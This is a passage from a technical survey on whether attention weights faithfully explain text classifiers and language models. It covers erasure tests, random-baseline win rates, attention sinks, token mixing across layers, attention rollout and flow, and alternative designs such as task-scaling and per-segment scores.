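sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives its label a probability of 0.90 for the full text, 0.60 without the highlighted sentences and 0.85 for those sentences alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.30 (0.90 − 0.60) and sufficiency is 0.05 (0.90 − 0.85). A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the highlighted text, and a low sufficiency score, because the probability falls only slightly when only that text remains.

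Attention gives every token some weight, so a researcher has to decide how many tokens count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. The classifier in the table below was BERT followed by a recurrent network and attention pooling. The random scores are averages over ten random orderings of the tokens.

| Task | Comprehensiveness: attention | gradient | random | Sufficiency: attention | gradient | random |
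|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.330 |
| Checking claims | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.122 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.081 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.224 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.487 |

Attention was clearly better than chance only on film reviews. On the other tasks, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights had little more effect than removing random ones, and on sentence pairs those tokens were less sufficient than random ones. Gradients scored higher than attention on comprehensiveness in all five tasks, but attention scored better on sufficiency in four of them.

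LIME did best on both measures throughout. It fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs for many altered versions of a text, so it has an advantage in a test that also alters the text. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses both *ERASER* measures, now for language models, and uses LIME partly because of its results in *ERASER*.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations differently. For example, a classifier labels the review "Wonderful, superb and never boring" as positive. "Wonderful" alone may be enough for that label, but removing it makes little difference because "superb" remains. "Never" alone is weak evidence, but removing it leaves "boring" as a criticism. Highlighting "wonderful" would therefore score better on sufficiency, and highlighting "never" would score better on comprehensiveness.

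Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible and argue that the measure must therefore match what the explanation claims about the model. Comprehensiveness fits the claim that the decision depended on the highlighted text, while sufficiency fits the claim that this text was enough for the decision. Counting how many tokens must be removed before the label changes does not resolve the disagreement either, because explanations that do best on that count may do worst on sufficiency, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

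### Legal cases without their top sentences

In December 2025, Pawar and colleagues published a statute-prediction model that is a rare recent test of attention over whole segments. Each law has three attention heads, which compute their queries from the law's text. The explanation consists of the sentence each head weights most, so it has one to three sentences. Many case descriptions named the applicable laws, so Pawar and colleagues masked all numbers. Otherwise, the top sentence might just have been the one that cited the law.

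Deleting a sentence is equivalent to zeroing its weights and rescaling the rest, at least in cases of up to 150 sentences, the model's limit, because the encoder processes each sentence separately and the model does not use sentence order. The formula for the logit is not exact here, because a non-linear layer follows the pooling.

Removing the sentences with the highest weights changed 43.0% of the predictions for Indian cases but only 12.2% for European ones. Pawar and colleagues suspect this is because the European cases are longer and more repetitive. But the European cases are only modestly longer, averaging 72 sentences against 57, so the laws the model chooses from may matter more. The Indian data cover 100 laws, some nearly identical in wording, and the European data cover ten. The model was also much less accurate on the Indian cases, and uncertain predictions are easier to change.

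Pawar and colleagues did not compare the highest-weighted sentences with random ones. Removing three random sentences from a case of 57 would probably change far fewer than 43% of predictions, which suggests that sentences with high weights are influential.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also counts changed predictions, but adds a baseline that removes or keeps a similar number of random tokens. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) ranks image regions by attention weight. Removing the highest-weighted region lowered the model's confidence about five times as much as removing a random one. Keeping only the top three regions gave an F1 score of 73.83%, against 36.87% for the bottom three. The same comparison would be easy to run on the sentences of a legal case.

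After the segments are removed, a test of faithfulness should compare the model's new output with its original one, whether or not the original was correct. Tan and Kok (2025), in *Explainable AI for Comprehensive Risk Assessment for Financial Reports*, adapted HAN to rate companies' risk from their annual reports. They removed set percentages of the words and sentences with the highest weights and measured the effect on predictive performance. Performance compares predictions with the correct labels, so removing a sentence that had caused a mistake can improve performance. The sentence would then look unhelpful even though it had determined the prediction.

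### The problem of unusual inputs

A review with its top words deleted may be a string of fragments unlike any text in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the model's response to such a text may not show how it uses the words in normal text. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned to treat as evidence for or against a label. If the prediction changes because the input is strange, the deleted words may seem to have an effect that actually comes from the strangeness.

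The objection is especially strong for sufficiency, since keeping only the top 5% of tokens removes most of a text. It is weaker when the test sets a segment's weight to zero and rescales the rest, because the new pooled vector is still an average of vectors from a normal text. But this test misses the information that the encoder has already spread from that segment to others.

Training the model further on texts with deleted words can make such texts less unusual to it, but this also changes the model, so the result may not hold for the version people use. Another option is to leave the model unchanged and compare deleting the highlighted words with deleting random sets of the same size. Both deletions damage the text, so the explanation gets credit only if deleting the highlighted words changes the prediction more.

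### Attention against random tokens

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) applies this comparison to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The test keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest importance scores and either deletes the rest or replaces them with tokens from other texts, a method called infill. Infill excludes tokens known to indicate a label. Because the test keeps the highest-scoring tokens, it measures a form of sufficiency.

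Their score compares the prediction with the model's output for an empty text:

retention = (p(kept) − p(empty)) / (p(full) − p(empty))

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an empty text 0.50. Retention is the share of this 0.28 difference that remains when only the selected words are kept. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gives a probability of 0.72, so retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. With infill instead of deletion, the probability is 0.61 and retention is 0.39. Repeating the procedure with 50 random sets of the same size gives the win rate, which is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is chance level.

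The table gives attention's win rates as percentages, with deletion before the slash and infill after it. Basu and Chakraborty averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads.

| Model | Review sentences | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
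| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Attention beat chance in 24 of the 28 settings under deletion and in 21 under infill, but the size of the advantage varied greatly. On film reviews, the tokens with the highest weights were better than almost any random set for Qwen but worse than most for GPT-2. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence that another will do well, even on the same task.

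Basu and Chakraborty also tested gradients. Of the 56 English settings under deletion, half used attention and half used gradients. Win rates were below 50% in 18 settings, 14 with gradients and four with attention. In one case, Llama 3.1's gradients selected "a" from the sentence about the gorgeous movie but missed its adjectives. However, nine of the 18 win rates were within five points of chance. For other settings, Basu and Chakraborty report confidence intervals that extend up to 5.5 points on either side, so some of the 18 explanations may be no worse than random.

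Attention did better than gradients in 25 of the 28 direct comparisons in Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests, whereas gradients had done better in Serrano and Smith's. The two studies used different models and types of gradient, but they also ran the test in opposite directions: Serrano and Smith removed the top items, while Basu and Chakraborty kept them. DeYoung and colleagues had already found both patterns in a single classifier, with gradients doing better on comprehensiveness and attention mostly doing better on sufficiency. Attention may be better at finding tokens that are enough for a prediction than at finding all the tokens the prediction depends on.

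Attention's advantage did not extend to BERT. When each text was tested separately, the tokens selected by attention differed significantly from random tokens in 33.2% of film reviews, compared with 57.4% for gradients. On the other four datasets, there was no significant difference between attention and random tokens for any text.

The method of removing tokens could change whether attention appeared faithful. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention's win rate was 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under infill. In 5 of the 28 attention settings, changing the method moved the win rate across 55%, the level that Basu and Chakraborty require for evidence of faithfulness. On film reviews, infill gave the higher rate for four of the seven models, perhaps because deletion shortens long reviews so much. A third method, replacing tokens with a marker for unknown words, reduced GPT-2's win rate on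 review sentences to 12.9%. Basu and Chakraborty rejected this method because it produced degenerate outputs.

Infill preserves the length of the text, but it can still produce unusual inputs such as "gorgeous a seductive an", and the new tokens may carry evidence of their own. Basu and Chakraborty therefore recommend reporting both methods and treating a large gap between their results as uncertainty about the explanation. For Qwen on sentence pairs, the two rates are close, at 77.3% and 77.5%, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

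Attention's win rate also depended on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 43.4% to 72.7% across five ways of asking GPT-2 to classify review sentences. A developer who tests an attention map with one prompt cannot assume that the result holds for another.

Random sets of segments used for comparison should match the highlighted segments in length as well as number, because removing a long conversation turn usually damages a text more than removing a short one. Short conversations also provide few sets to compare. In a conversation of ten turns, a turn chosen at random has a one in ten chance of being the most influential, so a developer needs results from many conversations to show that the turn with the highest weight is the most influential more often than chance would predict.

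## What a weighted segment vector contains

In erasure tests, removing a segment with a high weight often leaves the label unchanged. Sometimes the rest of the text holds enough evidence for the label. The cause may also be the vector that the weight multiplies. This vector can support the label only weakly, count against it, or have so small a norm that it adds almost nothing. It can also hold information from a different segment, in which case the attention map highlights the wrong segment.

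### Weight times own logit

With a linear classifier, each segment contributes its pooling weight times its own logit, so a segment with a low weight (pale on the attention map) can contribute more than one with a high weight (dark). For example, a segment with weight 0.9 and logit 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with weight 0.1 and logit 5.0 contributes 0.50.

The darkest segment can even count against the label. If two segments have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and own logits of −1.0 and 3.0, they contribute −0.6 and 1.2. The text's logit is then 0.6, so the classifier still chooses the label. This can easily happen in a favourable review that complains about slow service. The complaint is relevant to the rating, so a high weight on it is reasonable, but a reader of the map will think it is the main support for the label.

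Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, studied how training shapes the weight and the own logit together. Their simplest classifier has no encoder, so a word has the same vector hⱼ, the same attention score aⱼ and the same own logit sⱼ in every text:

aⱼ = hⱼ · V / λ, sⱼ = hⱼ · W, logit = Σⱼ αⱼ sⱼ

V and W are trained vectors, and λ is a scaling factor that the developer sets in advance. Sun and Lu call sⱼ the polarity score. They derived how a training step changes the polarity and attention scores, assuming for simplicity that each word occurs only in positive texts, only in negative texts or equally in both. Late in training, words tied to one label tend to have large positive or negative polarity scores, while neutral words' scores stay near zero. With a suitable λ, words tied to either label also get higher attention scores than neutral words. If λ is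 too large, a different term in the derivation dominates and pushes the attention scores of positive and negative words in opposite directions.

Experiments on real texts agreed with the derivation. With λ = 10, words tied to a label generally had higher attention scores than neutral words. With λ = 100, positive words in sentences from film reviews scored lower than neutral words, yet accuracy was 81.2%, compared with 82.2% at λ = 10. With λ = 10,000, the weights are practically equal, and accuracy was still 79.6%. On whole film reviews, accuracy stayed between 89.2% and 89.3% for all three values. The polarity scores were large enough to separate the classes regardless of the weights, so good accuracy did not show that the weights favored words tied to a label. A very small λ of 0.001, which should concentrate the weight on very few words, lowered accuracy on the review sentences to 55.3%.

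Sun and Lu also found neutral words with surprisingly high weights. In the text "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, and "progress" got the highest weight because its score was the least negative. They therefore prefer attention scores to weights as a measure of a word's importance across a whole set of texts. However, a single score has no absolute meaning, because only differences between scores affect the weights. In a context-aware model, a word's score also changes with the surrounding text.

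### Length and direction

Inside a transformer, more layers follow the weighted sum, so an item has no own logit that a developer could compute directly. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of what each item adds instead. They wrote the output of a head as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

where W_O is the matrix that the network applies to the head's output. The contribution of item j then has the length αᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖, and a map of the weights shows only the first factor.

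They applied this measure to BERT, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. BERT puts a special marker at the start of the text and a separator after each paragraph. The start marker's final vector is often used for classification. In an earlier analysis of the weights alone, these markers, commas and full stops received remarkably high weights. But their contributions, measured by length, were generally small. The table gives the rank correlation between the weight αᵢⱼ and the length ‖f(xⱼ)‖. The correlation is negative if high weights tend to fall on short vectors.

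| Token | Correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Start marker | −0.34 |
| Comma or full stop | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

For ordinary words, attention weight and vector length were almost unrelated. Vector lengths still varied, typically by about 22% around the head's average, so a map of weights is a rough guide to how much ordinary words contribute and a poor guide for separators. BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06).

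Brunner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the separator by a different method. They proved that, in a long enough text, part of a row of attention weights can change without changing the head's output. They subtracted the part of each row that has no effect and called the rest *effective attention*. For example, a token whose value vector is exactly zero has an effective weight of zero, whatever its original weight. The separator's high peak in BERT's middle layers disappeared when they used effective weights. Effective and original weights were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and in longer texts their correlation fell as length increased. Effective weights can be negative and may not add up to 1, so a heat map in shades of one colour cannot show them properly.

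A vector's length does not indicate its direction. If the class vector is (1, 0), a value vector of (0, 5) adds nothing to the logit, while the shorter (1, 0) adds its full attention weight. Two long vectors can also point in opposite directions and cancel. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure is therefore good evidence that a dark separator contributed little to a head's output, but it does not show whether a long contribution supported the label, opposed it or did neither.

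### Why attention sinks form

The separator in BERT is an attention sink, a position that receives disproportionate weight from many other positions regardless of its meaning. In language models that read from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters. The first token received 46.7% of the attention weight on average across layers, and 83% in one layer.

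A common explanation, set out in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), is that the softmax makes the weights in a row add up to 1 even if no item is relevant to the query. A head with nothing useful to add must therefore still assign its weight somewhere. The first token is suitable because its value vector is close to zero, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes, so weight placed there barely changes the output.

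This explains the use of a sink, and recent work explains several steps in how the first token becomes one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the mask that hides later tokens lets the first token attend only to itself, so other tokens never alter its vector, though all of them can attend to it. Every later token receives an average of several value vectors, and averaging evens out their differences. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), the first token's output therefore has an unusually high variance. Certain neurons in the next part of the layer respond to this output and produce a few very large entries in the token's vector. The network then rescales each vector before the next attention step. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that this rescaling makes vectors with such entries almost identical, whichever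 token they came from. Heads can learn to direct their queries to the resulting vector.

The chain probably doesn't hold for every model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the sink in GPT-2-style models, but notes that other models form sinks without one or another of them. Softmax alone also isn't enough to produce a sink. When Rizwan and colleagues changed only the training objective of a very small model, almost all of the sink disappeared.

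### Sinks that do nothing and sinks that share information

A vertical dark stripe in an attention matrix can come from two different computations. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguished them in vision transformers in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. A "no-op" sink has a value vector close to zero, which lets a head leave the other vectors as they are. A "broadcast" sink has a value vector of normal length and adds much the same vector to many positions. In one large model, sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones, whereas sinks in the deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and passed on a shared vector.

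Fesser and colleagues then set the value vector of a no-op sink to zero, which changed the model's final vectors little, as expected. Giving the sink an ordinary value vector or removing the attention to it was disruptive. The sink itself contributes nothing, but the attention weight it receives keeps other items from contributing.

This complicates erasure tests. If a researcher changes a no-op sink's weight from 0.9 to zero and rescales the rest, every other weight becomes ten times as large. The output may change a great deal, and the test would then rank an empty token as the most important item in the text. For a sink, setting the value vector to zero and leaving the weight unchanged is more informative.

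Developers who draw heat maps often face a simpler version of the problem. In a row with weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the first token is so dark that the other two are hard to see. Dropping the first token and rescaling gives 0.6 and 0.4, which correctly shows the balance between the other two. But the rescaled map looks the same as one from a head that put all its weight on those two tokens, even though this head passed on only a tenth as much of their value vectors.

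In a left-to-right language model, a first token that appears dark on an attention map cannot summarize the conversation, because its vector doesn't depend on anything that comes after it. A separator later in the text could hold such a summary, but the only way to tell would be to examine its value vector.

### Sinks in newer models

Qiu and colleagues added a gate to each attention head, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the input and multiplies by the head's output. The gate lets a head output almost nothing without needing a sink. Rizwan and colleagues report that this lowered the first token's share of the attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, but only to 30.1% when all heads shared one gate score. Production models now use such gates, including Kimi K3, which has an advertised context of a million tokens. Rizwan and colleagues found no published measurement of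 Kimi K3's sinks at that length. Gating did not reproduce the reduction in their own models, but these had only about a million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

Gating is one of several remedies for attention sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) lists functions that replace the softmax or filter its weights, and notes that it had been unclear how gating suppresses sinks. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* reports that normalising each head's output suppressed sinks and made training converge faster. In the vision models of Fesser and colleagues, gating eliminated the no-op sinks they could detect but increased the number of broadcast sinks. Adding spare tokens, called registers, only moved the sinks to those tokens.

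Newer models can therefore have much smaller sinks, and their attention maps should look cleaner, but the maps aren't necessarily more faithful. In a gated head, an item's contribution is the product of the gate, the weight and the value vector. A head may put 0.8 of its weight on the turn a developer expected, but if its gate is close to zero, that turn contributes almost nothing.

### How much of a token remains at its position

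All of this assumes that the vector at a position represents the text at that position. After a recurrent network or a transformer, the vector also holds information from other positions. Brunner and colleagues measured this in BERT in two ways, using 408 short texts averaging 58 tokens.

They first tested whether a token can still be identified from its later vector. They trained a linear map to recover each token's input vector from its later one, and counted a success if the result was closer to the right token's input vector than to any other token's in the text. In the last of the 12 layers, this worked for 93% of tokens.

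The second test measured how sensitive each later vector is to small changes in each input token, expressed as shares that add up to 100%. The token at the same position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share in 30% of cases.

The two results are compatible. In a text of 58 tokens, an equal share would be 1.7%, so a token with a 10.7% share still stands out from any single neighbour. This can make its vector identifiable even though nearly nine tenths of the sensitivity lies elsewhere. The other contributions came mainly from nearby tokens, although distant ones gained influence in the deeper layers. The shares measure sensitivity rather than the amount of information, so 10.7% indicates strong mixing but is not an exact proportion of the vector's contents.

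Mixing also helps explain why very different weights can lead to the same decision. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, computed the own logit of every word state in recurrent classifiers like those of Jain and Wallace. In an example sentence, most states, including those of neutral words, gave nearly the same probability on their own as the whole text did. The recurrent network had spread the prediction across the word states before pooling. Pooling then averaged logits that hardly differed, as in the earlier example with own logits of 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1.

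Tutek and Šnajder suspected that training gives the network no reason to keep each word's identity, since it rewards only correct labels. One of their remedies, called tying, adds a penalty for the distance between a word's state hₜ and its input vector eₜ:

penalty = (δ / T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

Here T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. To test whether a trained network relied on its weights, they made the weights equal after training and measured how much the F1 score fell. In the table, results for ordinary networks come before the slash and results for tied networks come after it. The last column is the average probability that a single state gives for the prediction, where 0.5 means that both labels are equally likely.

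| Task | F1 score | Fall with equal weights | Probability from one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentences | 84.2 / 83.5 | 2.8 / 7.0 | 0.71 / 0.59 |
| Film reviews | 88.3 / 87.1 | 10.0 / 56.2 | 0.63 / 0.53 |
| World or business news | 95.9 / 95.0 | 2.3 / 3.3 | 0.89 / 0.62 |
| Baseball or hockey | 90.9 / 91.4 | 9.8 / 39.7 | 0.81 / 0.58 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 92.4 / 91.3 | 21.6 / 31.4 | 0.57 / 0.53 |

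Tying lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points and made the networks depend much more on their attention weights in most tasks. Training the network to predict hidden words as well as the label had a broadly similar effect. The benefit was less consistent with more recurrent layers, which also made the ordinary networks less sensitive to their attention weights. With three layers, setting the weights equal lowered F1 by only 0.7 points on review sentences.

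A larger fall shows that the weights matter more to the output, which they must do to explain anything. It doesn't show that the network relied on the words shaded dark in the map. Tutek and Šnajder define a faithful map as one that highlights the words a human reader would call relevant, but Jacovi and Goldberg define that as plausibility. The evidence from single states is more relevant, since it shows that the states of neutral words no longer contain the classifier's decision. Tutek and Šnajder say the method is not foolproof.

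### Tracing weights through several layers

In a transformer with several layers, the weights of the top layer refer to vectors that lower layers have already mixed. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input. Both average the heads in each layer. And because each layer adds its input to its output, both count half of every new vector as coming from the item's own previous vector:

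A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

W is the layer's matrix of attention weights, and I is the identity matrix. *Attention rollout* multiplies these matrices from the top layer down to the first.

Take a conversation of three turns and a network with two layers in which a turn can attend only to itself and earlier turns. The classifier uses the final vector of turn 3, so only one row of the second layer matters:

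| Row | Attention weights W | Adjusted weights A |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, turn 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Layer 1, turn 2 | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.4, 0.6, 0) |
| Layer 1, turn 3 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |
| Layer 2, turn 3 | (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | (0.05, 0.35, 0.6) |

The matrix product combines the rows of the first layer in the proportions that the second layer gives:

0.05 (1, 0, 0) + 0.35 (0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.6 (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (0.25, 0.27, 0.48)

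*Attention flow* treats the adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow between the final vector and one input turn. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. Between the final vector and turn 1, the three paths can carry 0.05, 0.35 and 0.1, for a total of 0.50. The results for different turns need not add up to 1, because the method computes each one separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available.

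| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Product of the unadjusted weights | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Rollout | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Flow | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The top layer's map is darkest on turn 2, whose attention in layer 1 went mostly to turn 1. Multiplying the attention weights makes turn 1 darkest, but with the adjustment, turn 3 is darkest. The difference between these last two results depends on the figure of one half, which is an assumption. The true proportion depends on the lengths of the vectors that a layer adds together, which neither method uses.

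Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for unknown words and recorded how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for the attention weights of the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But the plain weights of the first layer, which still refer to individual words, reached 0.69, so rollout and flow gained little over them. On a sentiment classifier based on a smaller version of BERT, the correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

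Both methods use only attention weights, so they miss how much each weighted vector contributes to the output. Rollout counts a no-op sink with a weight of 0.9 as a major source, although it contributes almost nothing. Both methods also ignore the parts of each layer that transform vectors between attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads influence, not of how the vectors change.

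Rollout also does not depend on the class. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, it estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the final vector, whichever class has the highest logit. A reader would therefore get the same map when looking for why a conversation looks like a complaint and why it might not be one.

In a left-to-right language model, both methods also inherit the bias towards early tokens, which Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting first. *AtMan* (2023) tested an adapted version of rollout on such a model in a question-answering task. Its average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method. Rollout was meant for a different kind of model, but a developer who used it to explain a modern language model would have the same problem.

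### When turn 5 is dark because of turn 4

In a context-aware classifier, the same mixing takes place between whole segments. Imagine a detector of complaints that reads a conversation in a restaurant. In turn 4, a guest says that the soup was cold and nobody apologised, and in turn 5 she asks for the bill. On their own, the vectors x₄ and x₅ would give logits of 4 and 0. The encoder keeps turn 4 as it is but builds the vector for turn 5 from both:

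h₅ = 0.4 x₅ + 0.6 x₄

The own logit at position 5 is then 2.4. If position 5 has a weight of 0.7, position 4 has a weight of 0.1 and the remaining turns have own logits of zero, the logit for the conversation is 0.7 × 2.4 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.08. All of it comes from turn 4, but the heat map highlights turn 5, the request for the bill. Multiplying each weight by the own logit at that position would not correct the map, because position 5 would still score 1.68 and position 4 only 0.40.

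A developer can detect this by replacing turn 4 with a neutral sentence, leaving turn 5 unchanged, and recomputing the own logit at position 5. Here it would drop from 2.4 to 0. A real network's encoder is not linear, and the logit will rarely fall all the way to 0, but a large drop shows that the weight on turn 5 partly reflects turn 4.

Such borrowing is sometimes appropriate. If turn 4 asks "Shall I cancel the booking?" and turn 5 is "Yeah", only the two turns together express the request to cancel. A high weight on turn 5 is then defensible, as long as the reader takes it to mean turn 5 in its context. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, make the same point about words in a recurrent encoder.

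The encoder determines which other segments can contribute to a segment's vector. In HAN, a sentence's vector can contain traces of any other sentence. With an attention probe on a left-to-right language model, a weight on turn 5 may reflect anything in turns 1 to 5, but the vectors at turn 5 contain nothing from turn 6. Only the first turn's vectors contain no information from other turns. If the encoder processes every segment separately, as in Pawar and colleagues' classifier of legal cases, each vector contains information only from its own segment.

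| | Segments encoded separately | Segments encoded together |
|---|---|---|
| The vector at position 5 depends on | the text of turn 5 | turn 5 and the turns that the encoder can reach from it |
| Weight times own logit is the contribution of | the text of turn 5 | position 5, whatever text its content came from |
| A low weight on turn 4 means that | little of turn 4 entered the sum | turn 4 may have entered through other positions |
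| The reply "Yeah" | has the same vector after any question | can have a different vector after each question |

The second row is exact only if a linear classifier follows the pooling. Even when segments are encoded separately, other segments affect a segment's weight, at least through the softmax denominator. The weight of a long segment also doesn't show which of its sentences mattered.

Encoding turns separately thus lets people read a heat map the way most already do, but a classifier that has to understand "Yeah" needs information from other turns. A penalty like the one Tutek and Šnajder used for words could keep each turn's vector close to its own text while still allowing some context. They did not try it on whole segments, and if the penalty is too strong, it will remove the context the encoder is meant to supply.

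## Methods that correct or replace raw weights

To avoid the problems with raw attention weights, some researchers have redesigned the classifier. Others keep the trained classifier and either calculate each word's importance through the whole network or change one part and observe the effect. Some of these methods explain a single decision, while others describe what a component usually does across many texts. Accuracy scores measure only how well a design classifies, so they don't provide either kind of explanation.

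### A fixed score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras gave every word a score that doesn't depend on its context, a method they call task-scaling. Their classifier pools the words of a text as

v = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ hᵢ

where sᵢ is the new score and the rest is ordinary attention pooling. In the simplest version, training learns one number for each word in the vocabulary, and sᵢ is that number times the sum of the entries in the word's input vector. A second version learns a separate number for every entry, and a third adds a small convolutional network. In all of them, a word has the same score in every text.

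In task-scaling, the score can restore differences between words that the encoder has blurred. Suppose that a recurrent network has spread the evidence so widely that "superb" and "the" each have a logit of 1 before weighting and scaling. With a weight of 0.2 and a score of 3, "superb" adds 0.6 to the classifier's logit. With a weight of 0.4 and a score of 0.1, "the" adds 0.04. A map of the weights would still be darker on "the", so a developer who uses task-scaling has to display the whole product.

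Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the method by deleting words from the text and rerunning the network. The table gives averages over five datasets and five encoders for networks with additive attention scores. Results without task-scaling are before the slash, and those with its simplest version are after it.

| Ranking of the words | Label changes when the top word goes | Share of words to remove before the label changes |
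|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% / 7.3% | 0.44 / 0.39 |
| Gradient | 8.2% / 10.2% | 0.36 / 0.21 |
| Weight times gradient | 11.7% / 14.0% | 0.32 / 0.17 |

Task-scaling made the raw weights slightly worse at finding the most important word, but it clearly improved the rankings that use the gradient of the prediction with respect to each weight, because this gradient depends on sᵢ. On hospital records of about 2,200 words, the best ranking required removing about 220 words without task-scaling and 44 with it. The simplest version's F1 score was never more than 0.02 below the ordinary network's.

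These comparisons involve separately trained networks, so part of the gain may come from the network rather than the ranking. A network that changes its label more readily needs fewer deletions under any ranking. In most settings, task-scaling also reduced the deletions needed with explanation methods that don't use attention. That could mean that evidence is less spread out in these networks, or that their labels are less stable. Deleting random words from both networks would help distinguish these possibilities. Weight times gradient explains one decision, whereas the score sᵢ describes how the classifier treats a word in general.

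### A score for each segment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multidimensional Perceptron for Efficient and Explainable Long Text Classification*, did without pooling weights. Their classifier, SWIPE, splits a long text into segments, encodes each one separately with BERT and computes a score for every segment k and class c:

z_kc = w_c · hₖ + b_c

Each segment has a logit for each class, which serves as its score. The score of the whole text is either the highest segment score or the sum of them all, and the text receives the label if the result is above zero. Before the scores are combined, an optional gate multiplies each one by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that segment and the class. Without a softmax, a high score for one segment doesn't lower the others, so two equally good passages can both have high scores.

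When SWIPE uses the highest score, a developer can use the scores alone to work out how deleting any segments would affect the result. Suppose three turns of a conversation score −1.2, 2.5 and 0.4 for "complaint". The conversation's score is 2.5, the score of the second turn. Without that turn, the score would be 0.4 and the label would stay the same. The label would change only if the third turn were removed too, which would lower the score to −1.2. The scores therefore explain an individual decision exactly, but only in terms of whole segments.

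Training requires labels only for whole texts, but Wang and colleagues argue that the segment scores can act as labels for the segments. If a text with segments a, b, c and d belongs to a class and a text with a, b, d and f does not, then c must have a positive score. They checked this on dialogues in which annotators had labelled the key turns. The F1 score was 74.0 with the highest-score version and 81.1 with the gated sum, compared with 85.6 for a BERT model trained on the turn labels.

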